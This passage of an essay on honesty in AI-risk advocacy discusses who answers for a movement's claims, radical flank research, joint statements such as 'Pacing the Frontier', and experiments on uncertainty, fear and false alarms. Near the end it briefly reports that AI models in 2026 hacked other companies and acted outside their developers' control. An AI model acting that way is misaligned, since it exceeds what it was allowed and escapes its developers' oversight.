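But Lackey also thinks that a person can acquire authority simply because nobody objects. In her example, one of the protesters outside a dean's office, Mary, tells reporters what "we" object to. On the first day this is only her opinion about the group. If she keeps doing it and the others let her, she eventually speaks for them. An advocate who always says "we in AI safety believe" could become a spokesperson in the same way. Colleagues who disagree should therefore tell the advocate early, when a short message is enough.

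On Lackey's account, the press release headline that put the risk from AI "on scale with" nuclear war was the Center for AI Safety's own assertion. The center should answer for it, not the people who signed the 2023 statement.

Even if a movement can't assert anything, it can still mislead people, because misleading them only requires that they end up with a false belief. Asking who speaks for the movement won't show who is responsible. It seems fairer to hold responsible the people who could foresee the false impression and easily do something about it. These are usually funders, heads of organisations and the best-known speakers. Leahy and Gabe also single out leaders, funders and early employees, because other people copy them.

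### Why strategists like a division of roles

Some strategists want the public to hear extreme voices because these may make moderate ones more acceptable. In *Radical Flank Effects*, Haines uses the title phrase for the effects, good or bad, that a movement's radicals have on the reputation and success of its moderates. Who counts as radical depends on which aims, language and tactics outsiders consider legitimate, so the same demand can be radical one year and moderate the next.

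In November 2022 the climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London. Researchers surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,415 people before and after the disruption. Within two weeks, those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also came to identify more with Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, and to support it more.

Experiments on whether radicals help or hurt the rest of a movement have given mixed results. Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, in *The Radical Flank*, had people read invented newspaper articles about a protest with or without a radical wing. Among 485 people who read about a campaign over sustainable catering at a British university, the radicals increased support for the moderates. Among 455 who read about an American campaign against fracking, support for the moderates didn't clearly change, but the radicals lost support.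 *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* reports three experiments in which tactics such as blocking traffic, damaging property and inflammatory rhetoric reduced support for the cause itself, because people identified less with the movement.

A strategist who noticed only the encouraging results might fund an alarming group and then send a moderate one to meet the minister. The research only weakly supports this strategy. It mostly concerns what protesters do, and it doesn't show that a speaker who puts the risk at 90% makes another who puts it at 10% more persuasive. Moderate groups may also gain support even as support for the cause falls.

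Moderates in AI already use the contrast. Leahy and Gabe complained that the organisation behind METR's scaling policies had called the policies a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. They also said Amodei had used such policies to make a moratorium look extreme. One commenter replied that the moderates had helped the radicals too, because campaigners constantly quote company heads who admit the danger.

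"Middle ground" can be an accurate description of a policy, but it is no evidence that the policy is adequate, because anyone can move the middle by paying someone to argue for a more extreme position.

### Honest difference and staged difference

Suppose Ruth puts the chance of extinction at 40% and Tom puts it at 10%. They agree that she will speak at rallies and he will brief legislators, because those are the jobs they do best. If both give their own figures, they deceive nobody, although neither audience hears a fair sample of opinion.

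Now suppose both think the chance is 10%, and Ruth agrees to tell rallies that AI will "probably" kill everyone so that Tom's proposals sound reasonable. Ruth is lying, and Tom shares the blame even if everything he tells the legislator is true, because he expects the legislator to take Ruth's alarm as sincere.

One way to tell these cases apart is to ask whether Ruth would say the same things if Tom retired. She would in the honest version, but in the staged version she would have no reason to keep exaggerating. Ruth and Tom can also ask themselves whether they would be willing to tell the legislator about their agreement.

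The donor who pays only for alarming speakers is harder to judge. Each speaker would say the same thing without her money, so none of them is pretending. But she knows what impression she is paying for, and if she thinks it is false, she is misleading the public through honest speakers.

### Christiano on a truck

Control AI's *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* says the group formed in October 2023, shortly before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The group wanted to stop governments from endorsing responsible scaling policies, which it thought would let companies build ever more powerful AI without real limits.

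The group hired a truck to drive around Parliament Square showing a video in which Christiano gave a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover and an overall 50% chance of doom. A caption introduced him as a government AI adviser who had made ChatGPT possible. The back of the truck displayed the slogan "Responsible Scaling: No checks, No limits, No control".

The estimates were Christiano's own, but he supported responsible scaling policies. Commenters on Leahy and Gabe's post disagreed about whether the truck was fair to him. One of Christiano's employees thought the truck was about 85% likely to be at least partly an attack on him, and said the campaign should have asked for his consent in any case. Others thought the campaign had simply used him as a credible source, much as a news report would. One of them found the quotations accurate but worried that viewers would think he agreed with the rest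 of the campaign.

On the favourable reading, Control AI was quoting an opponent's admission to argue that these policies may be too weak, since even a supporter of them expects this much danger. That argument is fair, and Control AI didn't need Christiano's consent to make it, because critics must be free to quote what people say in public.

But the argument only works if viewers know which side he is on. Someone who saw a government adviser predict disaster, and then the slogan, would probably assume he opposed responsible scaling. This is the more serious reading, and it holds whether or not Control AI intended the mistake. "Even supporters of responsible scaling fear this" would have fitted on the truck and made the argument clearer.

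### What a signature commits someone to

A loose movement comes closest to speaking as a group in a joint statement, because everyone signs the same words. Readers may still attribute views to the signatories that the statement doesn't express.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Researchers later interviewed or surveyed 37 of the signatories. Many had neither expected nor advocated a pause, and many were not mainly worried about existential risk. They had signed to give cautious companies an excuse to slow down, to get regulators to act faster, or to get the public's attention. All 37, however, thought companies were deploying AI dangerously fast.

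These 37 people can't represent the tens of thousands who signed, but they show two ways a signature can differ from what the signer believes. Some people sign for an unusual reason, which is harmless because a petition doesn't list reasons. Others sign a call for a pause without wanting one, and this misleads readers because the signature is meant to show only that the signer wants a pause.

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 calls on governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Its signatories include Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can sign it honestly, and so can someone who mostly objects that nobody asked the public. Someone who only wants better safety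 tests can't honestly sign a call for prohibition.

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a milder statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that companies may be close to automating AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace" the frontier, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

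akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of names on the day it appeared. It had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, and 70 had added a public comment. The comments reveal how much one request can cover:

| Signatory | Comment |
|---|---|
| David Clyde, OpenAI | Afraid of every path he sees without a negotiated slowdown in the near future |
| Jeremy Hadfield, Anthropic | Doesn't think the present pace is dangerous yet, but wants the option to slow down |
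| Danny Sawyer, Google | Thinks pacing could do more harm than good if done carelessly, so someone should plan it |
| Dylan Moore, OpenAI | Wants the US to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advance |

All four could sign honestly, because each wants the tools to exist. O'Callahan (2026), an engineer at Google, says in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that he signed simply because he agrees with the statement, and that he believes everyone he knows who signed is sincere.

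The news coverage still attributed a stronger request to them. CNN's headline *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) is wrong about Hadfield, who does not want a slowdown yet. Nolan (2026) was more careful in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, writing that they wanted help building the tools to slow down "if it ever becomes necessary".

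The signatories said that society may need time to "address emerging risks". Soares suspected that this phrase was supposed to make readers think of AI models hacking other companies, while signatories meant machines that might replace humanity. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi replied that the phrase was "maximally ambiguous on purpose" and defended the ambiguity, arguing that a blunter text would have lost many signatures.

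General wording is a reasonable way to state what people have in common. If some signatories fear hackers and others fear extinction, "emerging risks" describes the group fairly. The phrase becomes misleading if most of them fear extinction and chose it so that readers wouldn't notice. Nobody has shown that this happened, and the signatories' comments include both kinds of worry. But only about 6% of signatories had left a comment, so readers usually couldn't tell what a given signatory feared.

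The list is also not a poll of AI workers. According to a count quoted by thezvi, the signatories made up about 4% of the people working at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind combined, and nearly 10% at Anthropic alone. The others may have disagreed or never seen the list.

### Praising a book without believing its title

Endorsing a book implies less agreement than signing a statement. "Everyone should read this" normally means that a book is worth reading, not that it is right. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a difficult case because its title is also its main claim, so a shopper who sees a famous person's endorsement on the cover may assume that the person agrees with the claim.

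Someone with a lower credence usually doesn't agree, even though the title is conditional. Suppose an endorser puts the chance of extinction from superintelligence at 10% and the chance that anyone builds it at 50%. He must then think that the chance of extinction if someone builds it is 20%:

0.10 / 0.50 = 0.20

He could accept the title only if he thought superintelligence was very unlikely to be built.

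Someone who disagrees with the book can still recommend it honestly if they state their disagreement. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, wrote in his endorsement that he was sceptical that AI was on course to cause human extinction, though he allowed that this might be a failure of imagination. He still thought the proposals deserved serious consideration. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, called the first two parts the best explanation of the danger for general readers. In the same review, he said that the thesis hadn't persuaded him but that he would happily recommend the book.

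A publisher may cut such a sentence from the cover. The endorser can ask to approve the shortened version, and can publish his own estimate where journalists will find it. If he knows that the book's promoters are presenting him as believing the title's claim and doesn't object, he is partly to blame for the false impression.

### What members owe the public

Anyone who signs or endorses statements about AI risk, or often speaks about it, should publish their own view, with a credence if they have one. This is the most useful duty and the easiest to meet. Joe Carlsmith of Anthropic did something like this when he signed "Pacing the Frontier" with a comment linking to an essay that set out his position. Publishing also makes it easier to check whether people hold the views that others use their names or words to support. Anyone who looked up Christiano after seeing the truck could find out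 that he supported the policy it was used to attack.

People should also disclose who pays for a campaign and who helped plan it. Control AI's website was anonymous at first, and commenters asked Leahy and Gabe whether they were behind it. The site later named a director who also worked at Leahy's company, and the Guardian confirmed Leahy's involvement. One commenter defended anonymity as protection from unfair retaliation. That is a good reason for a junior employee to sign a petition anonymously, but a much weaker one for a campaign's organisers to stay anonymous, because readers need to know whether two groups that seem to agree independently are really one group.

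Correcting allies is the most contested duty. Leahy and Gabe wanted people to push their acquaintances to state their beliefs in public. One commenter said he would press a button to stop AGI progress for 50 years, but didn't think it was very important to make everyone else declare their views.

A stronger objection is that the work falls on the people who least need correcting. Suppose 20 of a movement's 100 speakers are careful, and they spend a quarter of their time correcting the other 80. The careful speakers now do the work of 15, so the careless ones go from 80% of what the public hears to 84%:

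80 / (80 + 15) = 0.84

If the corrections fail, the movement's message ends up less accurate. Opponents will also quote each correction as proof that the movement can't agree, while the careless speakers face no consequences.

This is a good reason to limit the duty, though not to drop it. A member needn't answer every exaggeration from strangers who share her cause. She should speak up when an ally uses her name or her research, or says "we" on her behalf, because listeners will then take her silence for agreement. She can object privately first, and publicly if the ally repeats a claim that could change what people decide. Funders could take on much of the rest by paying someone to check the claims of the groups they support, so that the burden no longer falls on the most conscientious members.

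## What candour and exaggeration do to persuasion and trust

Publishing a probability estimate, naming donors and correcting allies seem likely to weaken a campaign. Most arguments for exaggerating or hiding the risk assume that honest advocates persuade fewer people than less honest ones. Psychologists have tested parts of that assumption, though mostly with official statistics, climate predictions and weather forecasts.

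### Giving a range

Journalists and scientists often fear that people will stop trusting a number once they hear how uncertain it is. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a minimum and a maximum, or read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". All of them then rated their trust from 1 to 7.

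| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and numerical range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and verbal warning | 3.51 | 4.19 |

Only the verbal warning significantly reduced trust in the number or in its source. When the researchers pooled their four online experiments, the range lowered trust in the number slightly, by 0.15 standard deviations, and hardly changed trust in the source. The verbal warning lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in the source by 0.21.

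In the fifth experiment, 1,531 readers on the live BBC News website saw one of three versions of an article about unemployment. Adding the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to the headline rate had no detectable effect on trust in the figure or in the statisticians.

AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* concludes that expressing uncertainty numerically to the public "is fine". That seems right for official statistics such as unemployment figures, because statisticians can calculate a survey's margin of error. An advocate who puts the chance of extinction "between 1% and 50%" is relying only on her own judgement, and her listeners may not notice the difference. In the paper's second experiment, readers who saw a range half as wide or twice as wide did not find the number significantly more or less uncertain.

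Climate predictions are a closer match because they concern the future. In *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions*, Howe, MacInnis and colleagues (2019) showed a representative sample of 1,174 American adults a prediction of sea level rise over the next hundred years. Some read only that the sea would rise about four feet. A second group also read a worst case of seven feet, and a third also read both that worst case and a best case of one foot.

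*Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (Stanford News, 2019) reports that giving people both the best and worst cases for sea-level rise, rather than a single estimate, raised the share with high trust in scientists by 7.9 percentage points. Giving only the worst case did not raise it. In *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*, one of the researchers adds that people who read both cases thought the problem was more serious, so in this case candour made the warning more persuasive.

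Half the participants then also read that storm surges could make the damage worse "in unpredictable ways". Among them, the gain disappeared, and the share with high trust was 4.9 points lower than for the single estimate.

This finding may not apply to an advocate who mentions the good outcome along with the bad one. Every figure between one foot and seven feet means that the sea rises, while a range for the risk of extinction may go down to almost zero. Her uncertainty is also more like the uncertainty about the storm surge than about sea level, since nobody can put firm limits on it. But the storm-surge statement doesn't test that kind of uncertainty alone, because it also told people about a new danger.

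### Admitting that experts disagree

Admitting uncertainty about a number is less risky than reporting disagreement among experts. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) sorted 68 experiments, with 38,947 participants in total, by the kind of uncertainty participants read about. Probabilities and error ranges had positive effects or none. Admitting gaps in knowledge sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. Disagreement among experts, or conflict in the evidence, accounted for most of the harmful effects and never had a helpful one.

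Gustafson and Rice counted significant results without estimating their average size, and they warn that many of the samples were very small. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025) later estimated average effects from 43 articles in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*. Their results are less reassuring about numerical uncertainty, which made attitudes less favourable by 0.15 standard deviations. Expert disagreement did so by 0.12. Neither affected how credible people found the message.

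These effects are small. A drop of 0.15 standard deviations would take an average person from the 50th percentile of attitudes to about the 44th. Honesty seems to make advocacy slightly less persuasive, but an honest advocate should be willing to accept part of that loss. A listener who becomes less sure about a policy after learning that experts disagree may simply be taking the disagreement into account.

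The harm from mentioning expert disagreement may also vary by subject. In *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics*, Gustafson and Rice (2019) ran an experiment with 2,247 Americans. Mentioning expert disagreement did some harm to messages about climate change but none to messages about genetically modified food or dangerous machinery. We can't tell from this experiment which of the three subjects AI resembles.

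Hiding disagreement among scientists can also backfire. In one study that Gustafson and Rice reviewed, reports of stronger scientific consensus raised support for environmental policy among people who trusted scientists and lowered it among people who didn't, possibly because they suspected collusion. An advocate who says "scientists agree" about AI may therefore lose some of the sceptics she most wants to reach.

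### Good news, bad news and trust

In *Lying increases trust in science*, the philosopher Byron Hyde (2025) begins with a paradox: trust in science requires transparency, yet transparency about science, medicine and government reduces trust. Hyde argues that the effect depends on what institutions disclose, because good news raises trust and bad news lowers it. Hyde concludes that an institution that wanted as much trust as possible would disclose only good news, and might have to lie when it had none.

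Hyde doesn't recommend this. He thinks the underlying problem is that the public idealizes science as infallible, so ordinary mistakes look like scandals. His remedy is to teach people how science really works.

Hyde's argument is about how much people trust an institution, not how much they should. A bridge inspector who conceals cracks will keep drivers' trust until the bridge fails. An AI advocate can similarly conceal bad news about herself, such as a failed forecast or a donor with a financial interest. People already expect bad news about AI from her, and Hyde's argument has little bearing on that. Hiding bad news about herself might well keep her more trusted for a while, but listeners need it to decide whether to rely on her next forecast.

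Concealing uncertainty can also damage trust later. Van der Bles, quoted in Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news*, warns that presenting uncertain estimates as absolute "may produce negative sentiment if people end up feeling misled". Her experiments didn't measure this, because nobody in them later learned that a confident figure had been wrong. In the paltering experiments, people did learn they had been misled, and their trust fell sharply.

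Hyde's remedy would take years of schooling, which advocates don't control. But they can do a small version of it by telling people in advance that some of their forecasts will be wrong, and by keeping a public list of how earlier ones turned out.

### Whether fear persuades

Exaggeration usually works by frightening people, so research on fear is also relevant. *Appealing to Fear*, a 2015 meta-analysis by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, covered 127 papers with 27,372 participants. On average, frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations more than messages that were less frightening or not frightening at all. They worked better when they included steps people could take against the danger, and when the recommended step was a single action instead of a lasting habit. The researchers found no conditions in which fear backfired.

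This counts against the idea that people generally shut out reminders of their own death, which Trippenbach and colleagues gave as one reason to avoid talking about extinction. But much of the research is about health, where a frightened person can get a vaccination or a scan. People can't protect themselves from a superintelligence that way. The best an advocate can offer is a petition or a letter to a legislator, which is at least a single action.

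The meta-analysis doesn't show that lying about a risk is more persuasive than telling the truth. A truthful account of a 10% chance that everyone dies is already frightening, and the studies don't show how much more persuasive it would be if the speaker changed "10%" to "certainly".

### Experiments on AI warnings

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already doing, as some critics say. They ran three preregistered experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). People read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its present harms or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms. Throughout, people worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

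That is good evidence that talk of extinction doesn't distract people from other concerns, at least immediately after they read a headline. It doesn't settle whether extinction crowds out other subjects in a legislature, because a committee can't hold hearings on several subjects at once as easily as a person can worry about them.

The result also helps interpret the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, in which statements about extinction came last overall. That test only ranked messages against one another, so a statement could come last and still persuade people.

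Trippenbach and colleagues also found that internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 statement on extinction and the Bletchley Park summit, and rose only in late August 2025, when newspapers covered suicides linked to chatbots. This suggests that a concrete tragedy gets people's attention in a way that expert statements don't. But the search data can't show how the same people would have responded to a well-made warning about extinction, and someone who searches for regulation may oppose it.

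A pilot study posted on the Effective Altruism Forum reached a more encouraging conclusion from much weaker evidence. Noah Wilson asked 100 Americans, 20 of them his friends and family, to read one of four short texts about catastrophic risk. After about three minutes of reading, 79% said they were more concerned, and about as many said they were more supportive of regulation. But Wilson had no control group and didn't measure anyone's views beforehand. People who have just read an alarming text can also easily guess which answer the researcher hopes for.

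Wilson describes the effect on concern as moderate, but the statistic he cites measures how much the four texts differed from one another, not how much any of them changed readers' concern. Those differences weren't significant (p = 0.18). The text that did best told a story about humans gradually losing control, and the one that did worst explained how AI systems pursue goals too literally. A larger study could reasonably test whether the first kind of text works better, but these results don't establish that it does.

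None of these three projects compared "AI will kill us" with "there's about a one-in-ten chance that AI kills us". An advocate who says she has to exaggerate to be heard is therefore guessing how that comparison would turn out.

### False alarms on icy roads

Even if exaggeration persuaded people at first, it might fail to persuade them later. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) studied this in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, using a game in which players manage a company that salts roads. LeClerc (2014) describes the design in his dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*.

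Salting costs $1,000 a night. Leaving the road unsalted costs nothing if the night is mild and $5,000 if it freezes. A player should therefore salt whenever the expected penalty is larger than the cost of salt:

chance of freezing × $5,000 > $1,000

This is true whenever the chance is above 20%. The researchers analysed the decisions of 354 students over 60 nights, of which 18 were freezing. Most players received advice from a computer, which the researchers set to recommend salt at different levels of risk.

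| Computer advises salt when the chance of freezing is at least | Nights it advises salt | False alarms | Money left if the player always obeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | $14,000 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | $15,000 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | $10,000 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | $0 |

The advice that earned players the most was a false alarm almost two times out of three. Advice with fewer false alarms earned them less because it missed more of the freezing nights. So a high rate of false alarms doesn't show that someone is giving bad warnings, because when a disaster costs much more than the precaution, good warnings will usually be false alarms.

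In an earlier version of the game, players followed the computer's advice for only three nights on average before giving up on it. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that the 2015 study found a significant but moderate cry-wolf effect, and that warnings worked best when they included a probability. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, which used a similar game, also found that false alarms did more harm to flat recommendations than to probabilities. A forecast that combined the two had most of the benefits of each.

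That fits LeClerc's earlier experiments, in which players who saw the chance of freezing trusted the forecasts more than players who saw only a predicted temperature, even when the forecasts were poor. A mild night surprises people less if they knew there was a 70% chance of it. LeClerc also found that players who began with a run of bad forecasts did not regain their trust when the forecasts improved.

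These were students playing for a few dollars in a computer room, and people facing real danger may be more patient with false alarms. LeClerc cites field research suggesting that most people who leave home unnecessarily before one hurricane will leave again before the next. Unlike people listening to AI warnings, however, both groups sometimes see the danger arrive. Players saw 18 freezing nights, and people on the Gulf Coast have seen hurricanes. Nobody will ever see a correct warning of extinction come true and then trust the speaker more, so as long as people are alive, the public record of such warnings can contain only false alarms.

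### Why a quiet decade does not refute a 10% warning

Suppose the invented advocate says there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years, and a sceptic says the chance is 1%. A listener thinks each is equally likely to be right. Ten years later everyone is still alive. The advocate's forecast gave that outcome a 90% chance and the sceptic's gave it 99%, so the listener's credence in her forecast should fall only slightly:

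0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99) = 0.48

The result would be very different if she had made a bolder forecast.

| Her forecast of extinction within ten years | Chance it gave to survival | Listener's credence in it after a quiet decade |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 48% |
| 50% | 50% | 34% |
| 99% | 1% | 1% |

An advocate who believes the risk of disaster is 10% but calls it nearly certain will therefore lose almost all of her credibility if no disaster happens, which is the outcome she expects. Her honest forecast would also lose credibility as time passed without a disaster, but slowly. If she had claimed a 10% risk in every decade, the listener's credence in that claim would still be 43% after three decades without a disaster.

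Many listeners won't do this calculation. If fuzzy-trace theory is right, they will have forgotten the number by then and will remember only that she said AI would kill everyone. Her opponents will readily remind them of that version. If no disaster happens, the outcome also looks the same whether the risk was always small or people prevented the disaster, so a successful campaign for safety rules could make its own warnings look foolish.

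An advocate can't make people remember a probability, but she can make it harder to mistake her warning for a prediction. If she says "this probably won't happen, and it's still worth stopping" each time, recordings will show that she said so. She can also predict smaller things that people will be able to check, such as whether AI systems will evade the limits their developers set. Unlike a forecast of extinction, those forecasts can earn trust.

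### The worry of 2023, seen from 2026

In 2023, just after hundreds of scientists and executives signed the statement on extinction risk from AI, one existential risk researcher warned colleagues that the campaign might have succeeded too soon. He thought AI capable of causing extinction was most likely more than ten years away. He feared that by 2028 the public would remember that everyone had predicted doom and nothing had happened, and that politicians who had spoken up would be embarrassed. People might then have stopped listening by the time the real danger began.

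Others replied that AI would keep doing impressive and disturbing things in the meantime, so few people would conclude that the alarm had been unfounded. He accepted that this was a strong objection. Someone else answered that impressive products could have the opposite effect, because people who enjoyed them and came to no harm would decide that the "doomers" had tried to hold back something wonderful.

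So far, events have supported the reply more than the worry. In 2026, AI models hacked other companies, so anyone who predicted in 2023 that AI systems would act outside their developers' control can point to a real case. That same year, more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked for tools to slow the technology down. Hubinger and Coxon also gave their warnings from inside the industry.

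The hacking is much weaker evidence about extinction. It shows that companies can temporarily lose control of a system, which is one step towards extinction, but they regained control. An advocate who presents it as proof that she was right about everything will be open to the same objection as the climate activist who offered wildfires as evidence of billions of deaths.

The new warnings also set dates by which readers may judge them. Coxon wrote about the end of this decade, and hundreds of thousands of people who read his post may remember the date. If 2030 passes quietly, they could treat all the new warnings as more false alarms, including Hubinger's, which gave a longer period and a probability. The researcher's advice from 2023 is still good. It was to say plainly that nobody knows when such AI will arrive, that it may take much longer than a decade, and that some decisions can't wait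 until people find out.

### One message or ten years

An advocate may speak to the same public for decades, but nearly all the experiments described here measured what people thought a few minutes after a single message. LeClerc's game came closest to measuring trust over time, though participants played all 60 nights in one session.

Exaggeration could persuade more people at first but fewer later. Suppose an honest message persuades 100 people out of every 1,000, and an exaggerated one persuades 130. Suppose also that years later the predicted disaster hasn't come, and the exaggerator is only half as persuasive as before. The exaggerator would then persuade 65 people out of every 1,000, while the honest advocate would still persuade 100.

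Honest: 100 + 100 = 200

Exaggerated: 130 + 65 = 195

An experiment that stopped after the first message would have shown exaggeration ahead by 30%. These numbers are invented, and the exaggerator would stay ahead if the loss of trust were smaller. To find the real numbers, researchers would have to give different warnings to large groups of people, wait at least a year or two, and then see whom they still believed.

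A halt to AI development would need governments to enforce it and voters to keep paying for it long after the vote that introduced it, so an advocate would need the people she had frightened to go on believing her. She may not care about the second message if she thinks one vote in the next year will decide everything.
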